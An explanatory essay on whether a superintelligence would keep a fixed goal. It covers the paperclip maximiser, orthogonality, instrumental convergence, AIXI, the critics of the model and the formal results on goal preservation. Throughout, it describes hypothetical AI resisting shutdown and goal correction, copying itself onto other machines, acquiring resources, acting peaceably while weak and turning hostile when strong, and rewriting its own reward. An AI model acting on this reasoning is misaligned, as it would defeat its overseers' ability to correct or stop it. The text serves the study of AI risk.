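# Would a superintelligence keep a simple fixed goal? The optimiser model of advanced AI and its critics

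## The fixed-goal optimiser and the case against it

A fixed-goal optimiser is a model of an agent that chooses whatever it expects will best serve one unchanging goal, given what other agents are likely to do. Much of the case that a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system could be catastrophic for humanity assumes that the system would behave roughly like this. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and most writers have since used a similar definition.

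Critics of the model doubt that a superintelligence would keep a simple fixed goal. They argue that a mind able to outwit humanity could also examine a goal like making paperclips and see that it has little value. Defenders answer that examining a goal gives an agent no reason to drop it, and that the model is an idealisation that competent systems approach but never fully match.

### The parts of the model

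In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it is conscious. Chess programs and people are both agents.

To describe what an agent is after, economists and computer scientists use a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. For a paperclip maximiser the number could simply be the count of paperclips. Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent has to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

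$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U(o)* is the utility of that outcome. In words: multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add up the results. The fixed-goal optimiser takes the action with the highest total. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that this theory of choice is normative. Its subject is how a rational person should decide, and it does rather badly as a forecast of how people actually do.

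A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make paperclips, and getting steel is an instrumental goal. If it found a better material, it would immediately lose interest in steel, but its final goal would stay the same.

Choosing well is harder when other agents are choosing too. The best move against a rival depends on what the rival will do, which depends in turn on what the rival expects. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Game theorists describe each player by payoffs, the numbers that player attaches to the possible results, and then work out which moves make sense given everybody's payoffs. They can show a player that a threat will backfire, but game theory doesn't cover whether the player's goal is worth pursuing.

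### Where the model came from

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out this way of treating strategic choice in their work on economics, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Separately, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being. He defined it by its abilities and did not specify its goals. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to let them keep control of it.

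Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, joined the two lines of thought in a piece of mathematics. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, started from the premise that most known facets of intelligence, perhaps all, amount to maximising some utility function. His agent, AIXI, works in cycles. In each cycle it acts and then receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number. Its task is to find the policy *p* (a complete rule for choosing actions) that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

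$$V(p) = \sum_{q} \mu(q)\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m)$$

Here *q* runs over the environments the agent might be in, *μ(q)* is the probability of each, and the *r*s are the rewards that *p* would collect there over a lifetime of *m* cycles. This is the expected-utility formula again, with total reward in place of utility. Hutter then extended this to an agent that does not know *μ*. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and updates the weights as observations come in.

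No computer can run AIXI. Even Hutter's cut-down version needs computing time that doubles with each bit added to the maximum length of the programs it considers. But AIXI is still used as a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, places it at the top of the scale of machine intelligence, above any superintelligence that anyone could build.

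The most important fact about AIXI for this dispute is that its reward comes from outside the agent. Hutter's reason is that people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round. His set-up also separates the agent's workings from the environment's, so nothing in the world can rewrite the agent. Genewein and colleagues list a related shortcoming, that AIXI cannot regard itself as part of the world it reasons about (they cite recent work that extends the theory to fix this). An agent built this way never faces the question of whether to change its goal. Because Hutter put the fixed goal in at the start, the mathematics gives no evidence that a real mind would keep its goal after considering the question.

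The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the gathering of resources, unless their designers took specific steps to prevent them. In the talk that accompanied the paper (transcript in Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he gave the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It would also do better with more computing power, so it has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. Both behaviours follow from wanting to play chess and understanding the world well enough to see what stands in the way, without anyone giving the robot a wish to survive or steal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old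 nephew easily followed the logic, while some very clever adults still disputed it angrily.

Most people now know the model in the form Bostrom (2012) gave it in *The Superintelligent Will*. One of the paper's two theses, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could, in principle, have almost any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, which can vary independently.) By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

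The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is a more careful version of Omohundro's point. It holds that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He dislikes calling these goals "drives", since people file tax returns to stay out of trouble and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

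### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom had introduced the paperclips almost in passing in the 2003 paper, while arguing that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the goal of serving humanity, with no wish to rebel, or it could have a completely arbitrary goal such as making as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he described how well-meaning programmers could create the paperclip maker through a bad mistake in its goal system. It would start turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

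Bostrom used the paperclip example as a thought experiment, not a forecast. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the example, explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to give a machine this goal and nobody has strong feelings about it. If the goal had been to cure cancer, readers would have started weighing the good of the cure against the harm done on the way. Because the paperclip goal is unlikely, the example is poor evidence about what engineers will build. It isolates a claim about what follows if a machine has both great ability and a goal indifferent to human interests.

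Setting a modest target does not obviously help. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise its expected utility slightly by checking the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, and then by checking those checks. Unless another action would raise its expected utility more, it keeps acquiring resources to run more tests.

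### A worked example

Suppose a paperclip agent and a rival both want a stock of steel, enough for 100 paperclips. The agent can share it equally and make 50 clips for certain, or fight for all of it. If it fights, it makes 100 clips if it wins and none if it loses, and the fight uses up effort worth 10 clips either way. Its utility function assigns one point per clip.

At a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 and sharing is worth 50, so the agent shares. At 80%, fighting is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, so the agent fights. The agent switches at 60%, where both options are worth 50.

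The agent's goal stayed the same while its power changed, though an outside observer would probably see a peaceable neighbour that turned vicious. Bostrom makes the same point about an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It may co-operate with people while doing so produces more digits, but its conduct changes as soon as it expects more digits from a world without people. On this model, a system's good behaviour while it is weak is little evidence of how it will behave when it is strong.

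We can also use these numbers to calculate how much the agent values instrumental goals. Moving from a 50% to an 80% chance of winning raises the value of its best option from 50 clips to 70, so it would give up as many as 20 clips to become that much stronger. If switching it off means no clips, staying on is worth at least 50. The arithmetic would be the same if the agent wanted hospital beds instead of paperclips, which makes this a small example of instrumental convergence.

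So far the rival has had no choices to make. Suppose it values the steel in the same way and also loses 10 clips' worth of value by fighting. When the paperclip agent has an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to the rival, so it does better to offer the paperclip agent a larger share in exchange for peace. Both do better than fighting under any division that gives the paperclip agent more than 70 clips' worth of steel and leaves the rival more than 10, such as 75 and 25. The paperclip agent fought at 80% because the only peaceful option was an equal split. Treated as game theory, the model therefore implies that the stronger agent ends up with more of the steel. Whether it does so by fighting or by agreement depends on which offers are possible and whether the agents can trust each other to keep them.

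Bostrom's strongest conclusions about limitless acquisition concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals, which matters for how much one reads into the scenarios of conquest. He concedes that where several agents of similar power face each other, strategic considerations complicate these conclusions in ways that nobody yet fully understands. For example, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) mention in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent might benefit from changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

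### The objection

The agent in the steel example will revise its estimate of the odds, abandon a plan that has stopped working, or switch from steel to aluminium. It can model its rival's aims in detail, including the chance that the rival will change them. But it never asks whether paperclips are worth making. Critics think this is a very strange gap in a mind that is supposed to surpass ours in every field, and Bostrom's own 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom" among those fields. People ask what their aims are for, and sometimes change them. A machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand this, and it is hard to see what would stop it from asking the same question about its own aims. Müller and Cannon make a logical objection, arguing that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two different senses. The usual reply is that the agent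 may well ask the question, but will judge the answer by its only standard, which is paperclips.

### Three questions that need separating

The two sides often argue about different claims, because "a superintelligence would keep a trivial goal" can mean that this is possible, that it is likely, or that it is a good way to model advanced AI.

The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with a trivial goal could exist. Read literally, the orthogonality thesis amounts to no more than this. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility and adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The claim is hard to refute because it is weak. Even a thousand well-behaved machines would not disprove it, so a critic has to show that combining high intelligence with a trivial goal is incoherent, for instance because great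 intelligence necessarily brings certain values with it.

The default claim is that nothing in how AI is actually built or selected makes such an agent unlikely, which is a much stronger claim. Judging it requires looking at training methods, commercial pressures and the behaviour of actual systems, because reasoning about possible minds cannot settle it. Omohundro's thesis is of this kind. He held that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the design of a rational economic agent, arguing that an agent with inconsistent preferences leaves itself open to exploitation. Bostrom also briefly makes a claim of this kind when he writes that a superintelligence which values only the digits of pi would be "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He gives little argument for this, and a reader could reject it while accepting everything else in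 the paper.

Writers can easily slide from the possibility claim to the default claim without noticing. Everitt and colleagues correctly report the orthogonality thesis as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal, and they correctly infer that a highly intelligent system need not come to see its simple goal as stupid. Two sentences later they write that such a system *will* use its intelligence to achieve its goals and will not conclude that those goals are pointless. That is a prediction, and compatibility alone cannot support it. Critics make the opposite mistake when they argue that real developers would never build a paperclip maximiser and think this refutes the orthogonality thesis.

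The same review records a dissent that concerns only the default claim, not whether a paperclip maximiser is possible. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, holds that superhuman capability need not come in the form of an agent. It could come from a largely automated research process made up of specialised tools, none of which plans towards a goal of its own. Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen reply that the incentives to give such tools wider powers would be too strong to resist, particularly if several organisations were competing.

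The remaining question is whether the model predicts well even if no real system fits it. Somebody playing against a strong chess program does well to assume that it will find the winning move, however it works inside. Genewein and colleagues defend AIXI in a similar way. They compare it to thermodynamics, from which engineers can learn a good deal about engines but not how to build one, and they admit that a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice. The fixed-goal optimiser is a good guide to capable systems if they mostly act as though they had a stable goal, even if their inner workings are messier. But if they regularly drop or reinterpret their aims when the stakes are high, the model will predict their behaviour badly, even if it is possible to build some other machine that never would.

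How long the goal has to stay fixed depends on what one wants to predict. An agent that reconsidered its aims once a year would, on most days, have the same reasons to avoid being switched off as Omohundro's chess robot. But a forecast that the agent would spend several decades turning the planet into factories depends on its goal surviving every yearly review.

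## Does intelligence include the ability to question one's goals?

Whether a superintelligence must be able to question its goal depends partly on what "intelligence" means. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal, so a machine could have it to a very high degree and never question its goal of making paperclips. General intelligence is the whole range of human cognitive abilities. Critics take these to include goal reflection, which means examining one's final goals and asking whether to keep them. In that sense, a machine that can't question its goal lacks an ability that a superintelligence is supposed to have.

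### The nanny with the dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) attacked scenarios in which a machine with a kindly goal does something monstrous. In the scenario his title refers to, programmers tell an all-powerful computer to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. In a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars.

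Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as a route to universal happiness. Loosemore found it odd that the same proposal from a machine should count as superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, in which an AI that has learned to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard objected that this AI is clever enough to control a galaxy yet cannot tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

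Loosemore tried to turn the complaint into a proof that such a machine would contradict itself. In his argument, the programmers tell the nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, that the drip is the opposite of what they intended, and that the plan is therefore an error. The scenario can only continue if the machine answers that it doesn't care. But a superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be off, and that it has to cut its calculations short for lack of time. It would believe that its conclusions might be wrong while acting as if they could not be. Loosemore calls this built-in certainty the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and thinks no coherent mind could have it.

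Loosemore adds, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, that a system that ignores an enormous error on this occasion has probably ignored others before, which makes it hard to see how it ever became superintelligent. He expects a superintelligent machine to notice the flaw in its own design and repair it, so that many weak constraints, including what its makers intended, all bear on each of its decisions. He cites the roughly seven billion people then alive as evidence that minds of this kind work, and says there are no working examples of the rigid logical kind. He insists that his argument requires the machine only to be consistent, not to share human values.

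A reader of the longer version gave the usual defence with an example. Suppose the programmers want benevolence, but their code defines something slightly different, which the reader called B001. The machine may understand that B001 is not what they meant, but understanding this gives it no reason to switch, because its goal is to maximise B001, not to do what the programmers meant.

Loosemore answered that this merely repeated the position he had set out to refute. But the example shows a gap in his argument. His list of weaknesses concerns errors of reasoning, such as a false belief about what a drip does to people. B001 differs from benevolence because the programmers made a mistake, and a machine that maximises B001 need not believe anything false. It can admit that it is fallible, recheck its calculations, accept its makers' corrections about pharmacology, and still continue the drip.

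The argument is much stronger when applied to a machine whose goal is to carry out its makers' intentions. If they protest, that is direct evidence that its plan fails by the machine's own standard, and ignoring the protest would be incompetent. Loosemore uses this argument against Yudkowsky's worry that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. He says that a machine instructed to ask before acting would ask before rewiring anybody. He is right about that instruction, but "satisfy the programmers" is a different goal from "ask the programmers before acting", and a machine with only the first goal could achieve it by rewiring the programmers without asking.

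Much depends on whether people can give a machine the goal they have in mind. Defenders of the fixed-goal model have long doubted it, partly because programmers have to write the goal while the system is too simple to understand them. A later, more capable system can work out what they should have written, but by then it acts on what they did write. This order is less clear-cut with today's language models, which developers train on vast amounts of human text before training them to behave in a particular way. A model therefore has a fair grasp of what people mean by "be helpful" before anyone tries to make it helpful. This makes the goal easier to explain to the system, but doesn't guarantee that the system will adopt it.

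### Is this only a quarrel about a word?

In online discussions the objection is usually simpler: a paperclip maximiser isn't really intelligent because it never doubts or examines itself. The standard reply is that this only redefines "intelligent", just as a man who claims that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge redefines "Scotsman" when he meets one who does and says that he is no *true* Scotsman. People would have just as much reason to fear a machine that turns them into paperclips if it were called something other than a "superintelligence".

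Loosemore anticipated this charge and answered that it fails where there are substantive grounds for putting two things in different categories. That seems the right test, since a biologist who denies that whales are fish has such grounds and is not just playing with words. Loosemore's grounds are that a contradiction at the core of a reasoning system will spread and ruin its other thinking, so a machine without self-doubt would also be bad at making plans.

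Loosemore has a strong case about doubt over facts and plans. A machine that never questioned its estimate of how much steel it had would soon run out. But the fixed-goal model already includes this kind of doubt, in the probabilities of the expected-utility formula. The objection works only if a machine that doubts its final goal is better at getting things done than one that doesn't. Neither Loosemore nor the plain version of the argument gives much reason to believe this.

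Some writers openly redefine intelligence and defend the change on its merits. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) proposes counting the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Agents with this ability could form their own view of an assigned goal and resist it. The paper objects that the instrumental definition leads researchers to build machines that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them. This may well be sound advice about what to build, but it is only worth giving if developers could also build machines that don't question their goals. The possibility claim requires only that such machines could be built.

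*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead uses "intelligence" for optimising within a given goal and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal deserves to be optimised. With intelligence defined this way, it accepts the orthogonality thesis. On this view, more intelligence does not automatically bring more wisdom, so a superintelligence with a bad objective is the most dangerous case. The two works disagree about what to call the questioning of goals, but both sets of terms allow for a powerful machine that never questions its own.

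*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a different objection. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In evolved creatures the two are connected, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about animals, and it bears on the default claim if engineers build minds by a process that resembles evolution. But it connects intelligence with survival needs, which an animal can pursue very cleverly without ever asking whether survival is worthwhile.

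### Two premises and two meanings

Müller and Cannon give the most careful version of the argument from the meaning of intelligence. They reconstruct the standard case for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as two premises and a conclusion:

1. *The singularity claim.* Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. *The orthogonality thesis.* Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
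3. *Conclusion.* Superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Unusually for critics, they think both premises are true, but each only in its own sense of "intelligence", which makes the argument invalid. A textbook example has the same fault: "Feathers are light. Nothing light is dark. So no feathers are dark." Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true, so the conclusion does not follow.

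They argue that the singularity claim relies on general intelligence, in which people imagine a mind like ours with more of everything. The orthogonality thesis relies instead on instrumental intelligence. They cite Hutter and Shane Legg's definition of intelligence, distilled from more than 70 others, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can have any amount of that ability without its goals changing.

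One could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so the orthogonality thesis still applies. Müller and Cannon reply that the thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part of the mind and leave open what the rest does. A defender of the argument has to use "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises.

If the defender chooses general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis means that a mind with every human ability, greatly enlarged, could have any goal. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe. They argue that a person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up, and they ask what would prevent a superintelligence from doing the same. They see four possible answers. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, it might be able to but never do so, it might reflect on them but never revise them, or it might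 revise them but fail to act on the new ones. In their view, all four conflict with the fact that human beings sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

If the defender uses instrumental intelligence in both premises, it becomes hard to explain why the machine would be dangerous. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero are far better than any person at their games, but they are not dangerous, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro's imaginary chess machine is dangerous only because it also considers electricity supplies, computing power and its opponents' psychology. These lie outside what Müller and Cannon call the "frame" of the game, the set of things the machine treats as relevant. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame that far would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

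Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order and stay alive, and his problem hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle develops, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that calling both of them problem-solvers hides what makes the general's task different.

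The example supports Müller and Cannon less than it seems to. The general gives up a battle because she still wants to win the war, so she has revised only an instrumental goal, as the paperclip maximiser does when it abandons steel for a better material. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it, but there too a wider goal overrides a narrower one. To support their argument, the general would have to conclude that her side ought to lose. Some generals have concluded this, but nothing in the example suggests that skill at command leads to that conclusion.

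### AlphaGo+++ and its forbidden thoughts

To show how arbitrary the line is, Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program with instrumental superintelligence. Under the standard argument, it can supposedly think that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that its chances improve the more it dominates the world, and that it should therefore kill all humans. They also give a longer list of thoughts it supposedly can't have, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it should avoid stabbing a human because stabbing hurts, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that some things are more important than winning at Go.

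The list of thoughts closed to the machine mixes different kinds. It includes the thought that world domination would involve suppressing people and might make them suffer. Any competent schemer would have to know that, since people who suffer tend to fight back. A Go player could also find practical reasons for preferring consistent goals. Only the judgements of worth, such as the one about honour, are hard to attribute to the machine.

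The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true. It is strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. Every thought on both lists is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them all and a superintelligence can do whatever people can.

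Strong accessibility is different because greater intelligence can reduce it. Häggström's example is the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude because part of intelligence is avoiding false beliefs. He then considers the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that wants only to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, the number of wins stays the same. Killing everyone therefore has a utility of exactly zero, so the proposition is false, and on this account the machine rejects it because it reasons well.

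Häggström reads "utility" in the machine's terms, but Müller and Cannon probably meant something closer to human welfare. He considers this reading too. If the thought means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine can agree and still ask why that should matter when its only goal is to win at Go. The answer would be different if moral truths motivated every sufficiently intelligent mind that understood them, which Häggström doubts but does not dismiss.

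In an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon said they interpret the orthogonality thesis as implying that the agent *cannot consider* whether a world with more pleasure and less pain would be better. A reader answered that the thesis is only about whether propositions motivate an agent, not which ones it can consider. Bostrom's wording supports the reader, since it pairs levels of intelligence with final goals and doesn't mention beliefs. For example, a paperclip maximiser could write an excellent essay on the ethics of killing if doing so would lead to more paperclips.

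Another reader suggested a way to imagine being the Go machine. You wake up in a simulation that contains a Go board and other people who are unconscious puppets. If white wins, everyone in the real world, including your children, goes free. If black wins, they will be tortured for ever. You would bribe the puppet playing black without hesitation, and you would take great care not to die before the game ended. You could still think about honour and fair play, but they would not change your mind. The story shows that a mind that can think about anything can still behave single-mindedly. It is not evidence that a real machine would care about nothing else, because the reader had to give you human reasons for caring about the game.

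### Doing without the word

Häggström also makes the more ambitious claim that all intelligence is instrumental. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal. If he is right, the word "intelligence" does not have two senses to confuse. He adds that people's flexibility about their goals may show only that they are unsure what they want, not that they are more intelligent than the Go machine.

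This claim is weaker than his point about accessibility. An ability that serves a goal can also have other effects, and someone who starts reflecting for a practical reason may end up wanting something different. If we attribute every such change to a deeper goal, no behaviour could count against the theory. Häggström concedes something close to this when he admits that part of his defence is circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

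The defence does not need the claim. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, defends orthogonality as a claim about efficiency, so it doesn't matter which mental abilities count as intelligence. The first premise of the standard argument is then that we may see AI so efficient at science, engineering, strategy and persuasion that people could not control it. The second is that efficiency of this kind can be combined with almost any final goal. Both premises use "efficiency" in the same sense, so the charge of equivocation no longer applies.

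Even with this change of wording, Müller and Cannon can still make their point about frames by arguing that nobody could be efficient across so many fields without also being able to question goals. In the online discussion, they say that an AI would need a high degree of generality to threaten humanity's existence, and that this degree of generality would rule out orthogonality. Because this is a claim about how minds work, a definition can't establish it.

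AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is a counterexample to the claim that every possible intelligent mind can question its goals. It has very broad competence but no means of revising its reward. Müller and Cannon know this and treat it as a limitation of AIXI, but a highly competent agent with that limitation is what a counterexample requires. AIXI doesn't show whether anything engineers could build would also combine broad competence with no goal reflection.

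Even the repaired argument from efficiency supports only the possibility claim. The default claim still depends on which goals real systems end up with.

### From being able to reflect to changing one's mind

The critics' strongest claim is that a superintelligence could examine its goals. Häggström agrees, and says that a machine unable to do so would not meet the definition of superintelligence. A machine that was merely very efficient could probably do so too. To predict and manipulate people, it would need a good model of how they question and change their goals, and it is hard to see what would stop it from applying that model to itself.

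Whether a superintelligence would question its goals is much less certain. Häggström leaves the question open. Humans reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which suggests that a more intelligent mind might reflect even more, but he suspects that the answer depends on details of design. Müller and Cannon ask why the machine's thinking would stop short, but this does not show that it would continue. No agent pursues every possible line of thought, and one that takes into account the time and computation thinking requires has a reason to prefer thoughts that are useful to it.

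Reflection may also come too late to prevent harm. One participant in the online discussion imagined a Go machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers, and proves every possible theorem about Go before noticing, 30 million years later, that Go doesn't matter. Another reader pointed out that a mind can reflect like a lawyer, using all its skill to find arguments for what it already wants, as very able people often do.

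The argument from the meaning of intelligence is weakest on whether the machine would change its goal. An agent needs a standard to judge one goal better than another, and Häggström thinks that a paperclip maximiser would judge goals by how many paperclips they would produce. A reader asked Müller and Cannon whether an agent must have some fixed goal to judge anything at all, and they acknowledged that they had no theory of this. Without one, they can show that a superintelligence would be able to question its goal, but not what it would conclude.

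Müller and Cannon assume that the results of reflection would not be random, but a non-random change in goals could still be terrible for us. They mention that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction is the best outcome ethically, and they think the idea has some arguments in its favour, though they don't wish to advocate it.

Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion to picture an agent's goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the agent reflects, and to ask where it could stop. If orthogonality holds, it could stop almost anywhere, whereas if every clever mind discovers the same morality and acts on it, it could stop in only one place. Both sides tend to overlook a third possibility, that there are a limited number of stopping points. In that case, an agent might give up a goal like making paperclips on reflection, but keep any of several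 weightier goals, some of them hostile to each other. A reader of Müller and Cannon gave the example of an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent without either changing sides. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goal than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would have to give it a starting goal that leads to a good final one.

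Some invented numbers can illustrate how much the critics have to establish. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a superintelligence with a trivial goal examines that goal while people can still intervene, a 70% chance that it then drops the goal, and an 80% chance that people could live with the replacement. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, which would greatly reduce the danger but still leave it very large. None of these probabilities follows from the meaning of "intelligence".

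Müller and Cannon conclude only that there is no sound argument for existential risk, and they allow that they may have made a mistake or missed a better argument. They also concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly, though they don't regard such a system as a general superintelligence. How reassuring their conclusion is therefore depends on how much a machine can do before it begins to question its goals. If they are right, AI systems should become harder to hold to a trivial or harmful goal as their abilities broaden. A system that planned well across many fields, understood the objections to its task and pursued it anyway would be evidence against their view.

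## Would an agent change its goal after examining it?

Suppose a paperclip maximiser asks whether paperclips are worth making, and somebody proposes that it preserve ecosystems instead. Häggström argues that it would still judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because it has not yet changed its goal. In most situations, it would keep the goal it already has.

According to the argument for goal preservation, an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its own final goal. Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later restated it as the claim that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it will still be pursuing that goal in the future.

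### Judging the new goal by the old one

Some invented numbers show how the comparison works.

| | Paperclips made | Ecosystems saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to preserving ecosystems | 1,000 | 500 |

The thousand paperclips are for the offices that manage the nature reserves. The paperclip maximiser compares the figures in the paperclip column and keeps its goal because doing so yields a thousand times as many paperclips. It may know the ecosystem figures just as well, and it can correctly predict that a conservationist would choose the other row. The comparison doesn't depend on a false belief or a refusal to think, so defenders of the fixed-goal model don't expect more reflection to change the result.

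An agent that wanted to preserve ecosystems would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, because ecosystems would fare worse if it did. A system therefore has a reason to defend its goal if its designers chose the right one, and the same reason to resist correction if they made a mistake.

The argument applies only if the agent's goal extends into the future. An agent that cares only about paperclips made before midnight loses nothing if it has a different goal tomorrow. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can easily copy itself, keeping the goal matters even more than survival. A paperclip maximiser could accept deletion if an exact copy continued its work, but surviving with a different goal, such as conservation, would do very little for paperclip production.

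The agent keeps its goal only because it expects keeping it to produce more paperclips than switching would. If it expected switching to produce more, it would switch.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it works for some agents and fails for others. Their agents act in cycles, as AIXI does, but in each cycle an agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function it will have in the next cycle. An agent that leaves itself unchanged chooses the one it already has. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any change to itself at any time.

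The agents differ in how they value the future. What the paper calls a "realistic" agent uses

$$V = E\left[\,u_{now}(h_1) + \gamma\, u_{now}(h_2) + \gamma^2\, u_{now}(h_3) + \dots\right]$$

where *u<sub>now</sub>* is its present utility function, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the histories up to each coming cycle, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later cycles count for less. The expectation *E* allows for the fact that the modified agent will be the one choosing the later actions. A "hedonistic" agent instead scores each future cycle with whichever utility function it will have by then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.

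The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each cycle. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives everything the top score of 1. To see what each agent would do, suppose *γ* is 0.9, so the weights on all future cycles add up to 10. Suppose also that the agent averages 0.5 per cycle when it plays properly but would average only 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess.

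| Agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Play it expects after rewriting | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goal | Makes no difference | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As good as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Careless | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because its future self will then give every outcome the highest score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and rewriting it, so it may rewrite it by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, even if the goal contains a mistake.

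Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will only turn itself into versions that choose equally well by its original goal. Every observation has some chance of occurring, so a successor that would choose badly after even one possible observation would lower the expected total. An agent that is choosing optimally will therefore pick a successor that also chooses optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each later cycle. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

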